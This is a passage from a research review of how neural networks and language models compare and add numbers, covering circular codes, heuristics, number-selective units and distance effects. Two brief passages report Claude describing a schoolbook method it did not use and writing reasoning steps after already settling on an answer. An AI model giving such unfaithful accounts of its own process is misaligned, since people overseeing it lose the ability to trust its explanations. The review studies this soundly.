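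One reply is to allow only linear maps, as Grant and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues did. The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, and in the experiment with recipients, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that the restriction is plausible because later parts of a network can easily use linearly readable information. It also notes that small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in clearly nonlinear ways, although at the time nobody had found a nonlinear variable that a pretrained large language model uses. The restriction makes a low score ambiguous, because the network may not have the variable or may store it in a form that a linear map can't separate.

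Another reply is that a map should also work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Even a single direction can overfit. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted one on 16 examples, it scored 100% on those and 68.8% on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead. But the perfect scores for random models also came from held-out examples, so testing on more of the same kind of input isn't enough. With numbers, researchers could, for example, fit the map on those below 50 and test it on larger ones.

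#### Features that the search creates

Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a search can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output. Swaps along the combined direction then make it look as if the property that distinguishes the inputs also controls the output.

To see how this could happen in number comparison, suppose a state has two activities. The first is the answer signal, which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the first number is larger. The second is 10 if the first number is even and −10 if it is odd, but it has no outgoing connections, so the network never uses it.

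A swap along the direction halfway between the two adds about 10 to the answer signal when the source has an even first number and the target has an odd one, and the network then outputs that the first number is larger. In the reverse case, the swap subtracts about 10, and the network outputs that the second is larger. So whenever the two runs differ in this way, the answer depends on whether the source's first number is even, although the network doesn't use evenness in its own comparisons.

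Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. The flexible maps of Grant and colleagues are particularly vulnerable to this problem because they can read from one direction and write to another.

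The argument extends an earlier one by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that a swap can work through a part of the state that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses such parts. That reply is less helpful here, because the network normally uses the direction that controls the output, and it is the direction's connection to the other property that is false.

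Hindupur and colleagues had a related problem when they searched for the second number's magnitude, because the direction they found partly encoded which number was larger. They instead used the direction of greatest variation, which they could find without the model's answers, and it still worked on 79.0% of trials. This result and the evidence from the attention head and the 12 units make it less likely that their account depends on a connection the search created. The directions for the first number and the answer do come from the search, so they deserve more caution.

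A direct check would be to run the same search for a property that shouldn't matter, such as whether the first number is even. If swaps along the resulting direction controlled the model's choice as well as magnitude swaps do, the 94.0% for magnitude would be much weaker evidence.

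## Could a network be using neither a rule nor a single magnitude code?

A network could compare numbers without a comparison rule or a single magnitude code. It might get exact answers from graded codes that don't form a line, or nearly correct answers from many partial cues (features that often predict the right answer without determining it). Researchers have found both in networks that add numbers, a task they have studied in more detail than comparison.

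### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Each number had its own unrelated symbol, and the training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, they got nearly all the remaining pairs right too, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not have done.

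Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a clock face, for example, each number is 30 degrees from the next, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, so 10 plus 3 is 1.

The network holds the two coordinates of each point, not its angle. For angles A and B, it combines the coordinates with these formulas:

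cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The formulas give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the computed point. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding a second circle, where each step is 150 degrees instead of 30, helps. On this circle, 10 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90, and they add up to 150, which is the position of 1. Here, 12 and 2 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 11.

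The main network in the study used five circles. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2, so noise would rarely turn an answer into the number next to it, even though every circle is a graded code. The absence of near misses is therefore weak evidence against graded codes in general.

Interventions support this account. Removing the waves for the five circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other waves slightly improved it.

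### Two algorithms with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can use the same circles in different ways. They trained transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers. A standard transformer used the multiplication formulas above, which they call the Clock algorithm. A transformer whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight used another method, the Pizza algorithm.

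The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. On a clock face, the average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 9 and 3, although the correct answers are 2 and 12. A network can get around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

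Both networks solved the task, so Zhong and colleagues needed other tests to tell them apart. With the Pizza algorithm, but not the Clock algorithm, the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, because the average of two opposite points is close to the centre. The team measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the difference between the inputs determines the score and near 1 if it has no influence.

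They also measured how a small change to each input's code affects the output. The Pizza algorithm adds the codes first, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | .85 | .17 |
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | 33% | 99% |
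| Accuracy with only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

When one circle remained, the Pizza algorithm's formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's outputs, but the Clock algorithm's formula still explained 75%. Researchers who had tested only the Clock formula could easily have accepted it.

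Networks also don't always learn circular codes. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular codes, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some placed the numbers along a line instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these solutions. That could be consistent with the variety of codes, since two networks can share an algorithm in outline but carry out its steps differently.

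### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. When these models add numbers from 0 to 99, their internal states represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and any one circle together form a helix. For the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, the position around the helix gives the last digit, and the height gives the number's size.

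To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's internal state with an approximation of the correct number's state. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer increased.

| Replacement state | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Actual state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
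| Smooth curve with nine terms | 3.09 |

The smooth curve, which resembles a magnitude code, preserved much less of what the model needs for addition. The line added little to the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the helix worked.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm. They found which layers build the code for the sum, but not how, so the multiplication step remains a conjecture. They also didn't test comparison. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers mainly along a straight direction, so a model may well use the circles for addition and the line for comparison.

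#### Rough size and last digit

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in both the attention and feed-forward layers of a model doing addition. Strong slow waves, which can represent a number's approximate size, appeared only in the feed-forward layers.

Anthropic (2025) found a similar division when it traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. If the rough path puts the sum at about 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95. This gives the correct sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

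When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries to the tens. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but have to develop their own ways of doing it. A model's description of how it compares numbers is therefore weak evidence of how it does so.

The steps a model writes before it answers are better evidence, because later steps can use earlier ones. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case where Claude settled on a number first and then wrote steps that led to it.

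#### Months without a clock

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular codes for months and weekdays in language models. A circle with 12 positions seems ideal for adding months. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the circle of months to answer questions such as which month is six months after August.

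The model apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, from months to ordinary addition, it gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Those answers may occur because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on a circle of period 100.

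Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a companion page to the study, shows how the circles work in parallel. On the circle of period 5, the numbers 6 and 8 are at positions 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle of period 10, their sum, 14, is also at position 4. These circles show that the sum ends in 4, but circles with longer periods are needed to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 units in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off just two units that track whether the sum is odd or even made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer, so the fast waves make the code more precise.

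Training doesn't seem to push the model towards a 12-month method either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that further training on months sharpened the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 but not those with other periods.

### Comparing numbers with circles

These studies concern addition, but similar codes could support comparison. Suppose a network's rough magnitudes show only that 49 and 51 are less than 5 apart. Subtracting the last digits, 1 − 9, gives −8, which is the same as +2 on a circle of ten. So 51 must be 2 larger than 49. The answer is exact, although the magnitudes are too rough to tell the numbers apart and the network never compares their tens digits.

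A network that used only one circle, with a period of 100, could subtract the two numbers' angles and choose the first number whenever the sine of the difference was positive. This gives the right answer for every pair from 0 to 49. But the signal is strongest for numbers 25 apart and weakens as the gap grows from there, so 0 and 49 would be as hard to compare as 24 and 25. When the gap is more than 50, the network would choose the wrong number, judging 10 to be larger than 70, for example. Testing pairs that are far apart could therefore reveal a circular code that tests on close pairs would miss.

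### A bag of heuristics

A network can also do arithmetic by combining many cues, none of which is enough on its own. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual units in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In Llama-3-8B, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of these units responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range.

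One unit responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all 31 answers in that range. For 226 − 68, a second unit that raised the scores of answers ending in 8 would overlap with the first on 158, 168 and 178. If a third raised the scores of answers between 140 and 165, the other answers would still be possible, but only 158 would get a higher score from all three units. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of combination a "bag of heuristics".

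The researchers matched 91% of the important units to at least one simple pattern. That figure depends partly on their criterion, because they chose the patterns by looking at the units, and a match required only about 60% overlap. The interventions are better evidence. Switching off all units of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points on questions to which their pattern applied, and by less on other questions. The model also did much worse when the researchers switched off units whose patterns applied to a particular question than when they switched off the same number of units with unrelated patterns.

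The model's mistakes also fit this account. Questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, but those units gave the right answer slightly less total support. So the model evidently doesn't fail just because it lacks a cue for those questions.

This account and the helix account may partly describe the same units. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 is part of a wave of period 10, and a unit that favours a broad range can be part of a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of the mechanism. But the 28 units that Feucht and colleagues found are more organised than the word "bag" suggests, because they form groups by period, and each group's combined output points to the right position on its circle. The models studied here mostly read a short number as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that models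 that read digits separately may work differently.

### 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Partial cues may also explain some comparisons. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked models to choose the larger of two quantities with units. To choose correctly between 110 cm and 1.2 m, a model has to combine each number with its unit, because 110 cm is shorter despite having the larger number.

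They measure how close a comparison is by its quantity margin. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, it is

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

with logarithms to base 10. The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. The first quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is about −0.04. The second quantity is larger, but only just.

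Sasaki and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. This looks like the ratio effect that a noisy magnitude code would produce, because the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the quantities.

#### What predicts the model's preference?

To look for another explanation, they measured how strongly each model preferred one answer, using the difference between the average log probabilities it gave the two answers. They then tried to predict this preference with a weighted sum of cues. The table gives the share of variance each set of cues explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

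| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a shared scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Number difference and unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Signs of the two differences | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Thresholds on the two differences | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| All the partial cues | 88.6% | 68.7% |

The signs record only which number is larger and which unit is larger, but they explain 76% of the variance for close pairs, while the true margin explains 2%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a bag of heuristics describes the model better than exact conversion to a shared scale does.

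The fall from 69% to 2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect comparison rule could produce much the same contrast. Suppose a model always chose correctly and with the same confidence, and the margins were spread evenly from −6 to 6. The best straight line would explain 75% of the variance in its preferences across all pairs but only about 5% for close pairs, because the line changes little near zero, where the model's preference jumps. The sign of the margin would have been a fairer predictor to compare with the signs of the two differences.

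The 76% is stronger evidence. When the units differ, the signs can be the same for pairs with different answers. They are the same for 110 cm and 1.2 m as for 130 cm and 1.2 m, because the first quantity has the larger number and the smaller unit in both pairs. A perfect model would choose 1.2 m from the first pair and 130 cm from the second, so the signs wouldn't help predict its choices. They would help only when the units match and the larger number is always right. Unless most of the close pairs shared a unit, it is hard to see how the signs could predict the model's choices so well without the model relying on them or on something closely related.

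The one clear exception is lengths that could mix metric and imperial units, where the signs were useless for close pairs but the full set of partial cues still explained 64% of the variance. The signs may be too crude for these units. A yard is 0.91 metres, but the sign of the unit difference is the same for a yard and a metre as for a millimetre and a mile.

#### What the interventions add

Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to look for parts of the internal state that hold the number difference and the unit difference. They took the number difference from one comparison and the unit difference from another, and copied both into a third. For example, a number difference of 2.4 and a unit difference of −5 add up to −2.6, so the model should choose the second quantity.

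The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit. At the four layers where they report repeated searches, between 88% and 96% of the swaps had the predicted result, compared with 50% for guessing. They also searched for the two lengths on a shared scale, the four original numbers and unit sizes, and the number difference with separate unit sizes. Swaps based on each of these did better than guessing but worse than swaps based on the two differences. The same pattern appeared in other models and with other units.

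These results are good evidence that the model's state contains something like the two differences and that they affect its answers. They are weaker evidence for heuristics, because the predicted answer depends on the exact sum of the differences, which is the true margin, so a model that calculated both differences and added them correctly would pass the same test. Swaps with a small margin would be more informative. For example, if the unit difference is −2, an exact rule chooses the second quantity when the number difference is 1.9 and the first when it is 2.1, while a model that relied only on the signs would give the same answer in both cases.

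Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism. Their results also mainly describe small models that answer immediately. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned in writing, it often converted the units explicitly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, for example, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

### How conflicting cues imitate noise

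Partial cues can produce a smooth ratio effect without any noise or internal scale. Suppose a model chooses the quantity with the larger unit, and looks at the numbers only when the units match. Its four units are the millimetre, centimetre, metre and kilometre. If the experimenter picks the units at random and spreads the numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10,000, the model gets these results:

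| How many times larger | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Barely larger | 69% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The model uses the same two cues for every pair, and neither cue becomes less reliable in itself. Accuracy rises as the lengths get further apart because the mix of pairs changes. When two lengths are almost equal but their units differ, the one with the larger unit must have the smaller number, so the cues conflict. When one length is a million times the other, the larger one hardly ever has the smaller unit.

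This simple model improves much more slowly than a typical noisy magnitude code, which would be almost perfect once one quantity was ten times the other. The real models also improved faster than the simple model. But with more cues, such as whether one number is at least ten or a hundred times the other, the simple model's accuracy curve could become steep enough to resemble that of a noisy magnitude code.

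Sasaki and colleagues show that errors cluster on pairs where the number difference and the unit difference cancel out. Those pairs also have small margins, so this pattern fits both accounts. We can separate the accounts by testing pairs that have the same margin but different cues.

| Pair (larger first) | Times larger | Larger number | Larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m and 1.1 m | 1.09 | right | same unit |
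| 1.2 m and 110 cm | 1.09 | wrong | right |
| 120 cm and 1.1 m | 1.09 | right | wrong |
| 2 cm and 1 mm | 20 | right | right |
| 1 m and 5 cm | 20 | wrong | right |
| 2,000 cm and 1 m | 20 | right | wrong |

A model with a noisy magnitude code on a shared scale should do about equally well on all three pairs with a ratio of 1.09, and almost perfectly on all three with a ratio of 20. A model that relies on the cues should do best when they agree or the units match. When the cues conflict, it should do well on one kind of pair and badly on the other, depending on which cue it weights more.

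The two kinds of conflict need separate results. A model that always favours the larger unit gets the pair 1.2 m and 110 cm right but the pair 120 cm and 1.1 m wrong. An average of 50% would hide this pattern, as with position bias. Noise from converting units would lower accuracy on both pairs, without this consistent difference.

For metric units, the cues can agree only when one length is more than ten times the other, because even a centimetre is ten times a millimetre. Metres and yards are close enough in size to test agreement and conflict at about the same ratio. The cues agree for 1.1 metres and 1 yard and conflict for 1.32 yards and 1 metre, and in both pairs the first length is about 1.2 times the second.

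### When many cues amount to a magnitude code

A defender of magnitude codes could reply that enough partial cues together form a magnitude code, as in a thermometer code, where each unit acts as a threshold. If a network had cues for whether a number exceeds 1, 10, 100 and so on, their sum would rise roughly with the logarithm of the number, and extra thresholds would make the rise smoother.

Treating the largest sets of cues as evidence against magnitude is open to a serious objection. If thresholds on the number difference and unit difference were close enough together and had matching weights, they could reproduce the quantity margin almost exactly. Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair, so every cue in such a set could count as a heuristic even though their sum followed the correct rule.

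The reply is weaker for the two signs. They don't indicate how much larger one number is than another, so they aren't enough to resolve a conflict correctly for every pair. But for close metric lengths, they explained Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences slightly better than the thresholds did. This favours the partial-cue explanation for that model and those pairs, though a more detailed set of cues could behave like a magnitude code elsewhere.

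The spacing and weights of the thresholds also visibly affect performance. If the thresholds are widely spaced, performance should change suddenly at each one and hardly change between them. If the number cues have more weight than the unit cues, pairs with the same margin should differ in difficulty. If there are no thresholds beyond a certain size, the network should fail on larger numbers. The local comparison units in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry the same risk.

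## When does a human-like error pattern mean a human-like mechanism?

Noisy magnitudes, exact rules and combinations of partial cues can all make close pairs harder to compare. Researchers still often take a distance effect in a network as a sign that it compares numbers the way people do. The argument has four steps:

1. People show a distance effect when they compare numbers.
2. They show it because they compare analogue magnitudes.
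3. This network shows a distance effect.
4. Therefore this network compares analogue magnitudes too.

Shaki and colleagues argued much like this about GPT-3. They first considered other explanations, including that the effect came from similar items having similar embeddings. They still found the effect for animal sizes when they put spaces between the letters of the animals' names, so embeddings of whole words could not be the only cause. They then attributed the effect to "some kind of a 'mental number line', as with humans".

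The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because a network's weights or decision stage can also produce a distance effect. The second premise is also in doubt, since Krajcsi and colleagues attribute the effect for digits to the digits' associations with "small" and "large". If they are right, a close match between a network and people would suggest that the network uses associations too.

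A distance effect can still be evidence of a magnitude code, but the evidence is weaker the more often networks without that code also show the effect. Suppose that 95% of networks with a magnitude code and 80% of networks without one show the effect. If the initial probability of a magnitude code is 50%, finding the effect raises it to only about 54%. If just 5% of networks without the code showed the effect, finding it would raise the probability to 95%.

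### Number-tuned units in vision networks

The main test case is networks that process images of dots, which researchers have used to ask whether a sense of number could arise without teaching about numbers. In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network to reconstruct images instead of labelling them. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, they used 51,200 images with up to 32 objects, and the activity of some units came to rise or fall steadily with the number of objects. A linear readout then learned to compare numbers from the network's internal states. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that the model reproduced the behavioural signature of people and animals.

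In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) tested a network that had learned to recognise objects in about 1.2 million photographs. They showed it 336 images with 1 to 30 items. Some images had dots of random sizes, some had dots with the same total area and density, and some had varied shapes within the same overall outline. A unit counted as number-selective if its activity varied significantly with number but not with the type of image.

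Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Each responded most strongly to one preferred number and less to numbers further away, as in a place code. Their response curves were more symmetrical on a compressed scale than on a linear one.

Nasr and colleagues needed several types of image because number is hard to separate from other features. If n equal circles have a fixed total area, their total edge length grows with √n, so nine dots have three times the edge length of one. If the total edge length is fixed instead, the total area is proportional to 1/n, so nine dots cover a ninth of the area that one does. A unit that responded only to edges could therefore look number-selective in the first set of images but not in the second.

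To test whether the selective units were useful, the researchers trained a small additional network to judge from their activity whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people, it made more errors when the numbers were close together or larger. But these effects add little independent evidence, because units that respond similarly to 8 and 9 necessarily make 8 and 9 hard to tell apart. The additional network learned from labelled pairs, so only the number-selective units arose without teaching.

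### The same units without training

In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in untrained networks with random weights. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) reports that these units followed Weber's law and supported number comparison, even when judging by the total area of the dots would have given the wrong answer. The researchers traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number of dots increases.

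For example, suppose one unit's activity is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 for one to seven dots, and another's is 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8 and 7. A unit that adds them has an activity of 11, 12, 13, 14, 13, 12 and 11, so it responds most strongly to four dots. Random connections will produce some combinations like this by chance.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had already found number-selective units in an untrained network, where they made up 12.8% of the final layer. They also repeated the test on a network trained to recognise objects, using more than the seven images Nasr and colleagues had used for each combination of number and image type. With 20 images, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They conclude that the original finding came from testing too few images for such a large network.

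The size of the network can't be the whole explanation. Each unit is tested separately, so a unit that responded to nothing would pass about 1% of the time, however many units the network had. A more likely explanation is that the criterion gets stricter as images are added. It requires image type to have no significant effect, and with enough images even a slight effect becomes significant. A unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to dot size could pass with 7 images and fail with 80. The result is good evidence that the network had few, if any, units that respond to number alone, but its units could still carry information about number.

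But units can meet the criterion. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to identify the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination.

#### What an untrained baseline changes

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps to show which of its properties come from learning. If 12.8% of units are number-selective before training and 9.6% are after training on objects, then learning to recognise objects doesn't explain why such units exist. The units could still be useful, and Kim's team sees them as a model of how an innate number sense might arise.

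Untrained networks also contain units selective for things other than number. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units in random networks that are selective for faces and for 39 of 1,000 object classes, including the gazania, a kind of flower. Anyone who interprets number-selective units as an innate number sense should therefore explain why gazania-selective units aren't an innate sense of gazanias.

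Training may still change the units. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that preferred numbers in an untrained network clustered at the ends of the range, and that responses varied more than in a trained network. A unit that prefers 1 may simply respond less as number increases, and a unit that prefers 30 may simply respond more. Nasr and colleagues' trained network also had many such units, with 31% of its selective units preferring 1 and 4% preferring 30. The best evidence of learning would be a clear difference between trained and untrained networks on the same measure.

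The baseline also depends on the input. Images of eight and nine dots tend to look more alike than images of one and nine dots, but the same is not true of the written digits. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, found that an untrained network could distinguish handwritten digits, but its tuning to them did not reproduce the distance and size effects. A distance effect is therefore better evidence that a network has learned an order when the inputs are numerals than when they are dots.

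### Judging number without number-tuned units

Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, asked whether Zhang and Wu's result came from training on photographs but testing on dots. They used computer-generated images of everyday objects, such as bottles and donuts, for both training and testing. One kind of network learned to recognise the objects, another to identify how many there were, and a third to do both. They then used 16,000 test images to look for number-selective units.

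| Training | Number-selective units | Share of final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

The networks trained on number judged it fairly well. The network trained only on objects did poorly even though it had the most number-selective units, so counting such units is a poor way to find out whether a network can judge number. Brandes and colleagues suggest that information about number is spread across many units, none of which has to respond to number alone.

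Other work supports this. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that number detectors were not critical to the network's overall representation of number. Brandes and colleagues also discuss *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, in which number was easier to read from an object-trained network when the number-selective units were left out. Brandes and colleagues did not find number information in their own network after training it on objects. This may be because their network had to separate 16 closely spaced numbers, while the other had to separate only six widely spaced ones.

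### A number line from learning to see?

In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) tracked ResNet-50, an object-recognition network, over 90 passes through its training photographs. After each pass, they showed it images of one to nine items and recorded its internal state just before the output. They then measured the cosine similarity between the states for each of the 36 pairs of numbers, assuming that people would take longer to compare numbers with more similar states.

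They measured the distance effect as the correlation between similarity and the difference between the two numbers, which should be negative. The size effect was the correlation between similarity and the numbers' average, which should be positive. For the ratio effect, they measured how well an exponential curve predicted similarity from the ratio of the larger number to the smaller.

All three effects were absent after the first pass and appeared with further training. The distance and ratio effects were weakest for the most varied images, and the size effect was small throughout. Wang and Varma also tested whether each effect grew along a power curve, a common shape for human learning. The table shows how much of the variance across training the curve explained.

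| Images | Distance effect | Size effect | Ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, equal total area | .49 | .04 | .35 |
| Circles, equal total circumference | .43 | .00 | .39 |
| Shapes differ between images | .39 | .13 | .36 |
| Shapes and areas differ between images | .38 | .25 | .48 |
| Shapes and areas differ within an image | .00 | .26 | .15 |
| Pictures from the web | .12 | .15 | .01 |

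These figures measure how regularly each effect grew, not how strong it became. The growth was moderately regular for the distance and ratio effects in the first four sets, but not in the last two.

Wang and Varma conclude that the network learned a human-like representation of number as a side effect of classifying images. Their results support the narrower claim that states for close numbers became more similar than states for distant ones. The network never had to choose the larger number, so there are no errors or response times to compare with people's. The distance and ratio effects are closely related for numbers from 1 to 9, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

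The researchers also reconstructed the network's number line, which came to resemble the human one. But they restricted the method to one dimension, so it would have put the numbers on a line whatever the network's states, and only the numbers' order and spacing are evidence. They also took the first measurement after a training pass through 1.28 million photographs, so the study has no untrained baseline for its claim that the effects come from learning.

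A second experiment tested 43 geometric concepts. The network had to find the odd one out among six images, and Wang and Varma compared its progress with the accuracy of people aged 6 to 51, treating two passes through the photographs as one year of life. The two curves correlated at .50, but any two curves that rise over time tend to correlate. They report a developmental match for four of the seven classes of concept, with correlations of .54 for geometrical figures, .50 for Euclidean geometry, .23 for metric properties and −.05 for topology. The evidence is much weaker for the last two.

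### Distance effects in ordered lists

A distance effect doesn't require numbers. In a transitive inference task, people or animals learn an arbitrary order from neighbouring pairs, such as A beats B and B beats C. They then judge pairs they haven't seen together, such as B and D, and usually do better when the two items are further apart in the order. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) study how learning systems generalise in this task. A simple case is enough to explain the distance effect.

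Suppose a network learns one score for each of seven items, A to G, and its output for a pair is the first item's score minus the second's. Training on neighbouring pairs moves each output towards 1:

s(A) − s(B) = 1

s(B) − s(C) = 1

s(C) − s(D) = 1

Adding these equations gives s(A) − s(D) = 3, because the scores for B and C cancel. In general, the output for items k places apart is k. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the output, the network will be right 84% of the time for neighbours, 98% for items two places apart and 99.9% for items three places apart. The network therefore shows a distance effect, even though its training included only neighbours and no numbers.

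The effect comes from learning by error correction. How often each item wins can't explain it, because B, C, D, E and F each win half of their training pairs. If all the scores start at zero, the gains and losses of these five items cancel on the first pass, so only A rises and only G falls. The output for A and B is now partly right, so on the next pass B loses less from that pair than it gains from beating C, and its score rises. The order spreads inwards from the two ends, which may help explain why learners often do better on pairs that include an end item.

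*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found both effects in a transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven items. The model's internal states for pairs were arranged by how far apart the two items were and which came first.

The scores are an internal scale, as a defender of magnitude codes could point out, but the scale reflects rank and would look the same if the items were people ordered by height. A distance effect can therefore be evidence of an ordered internal scale without being evidence of a sense of quantity. Rank and quantity can be distinguished when the numbers are unevenly spaced, as when Krajcsi and Kojouharova left out 4, 5 and 6.

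An exception to the order can test the score account. Suppose each item from A to G beats every item after it, except that F beats B. F's score would then have to be both lower than B's, to fit the order, and higher, to fit the exception, so a network that learns the exception must use more than one score per item. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) introduces a task of this kind.

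### When shared effects are good evidence

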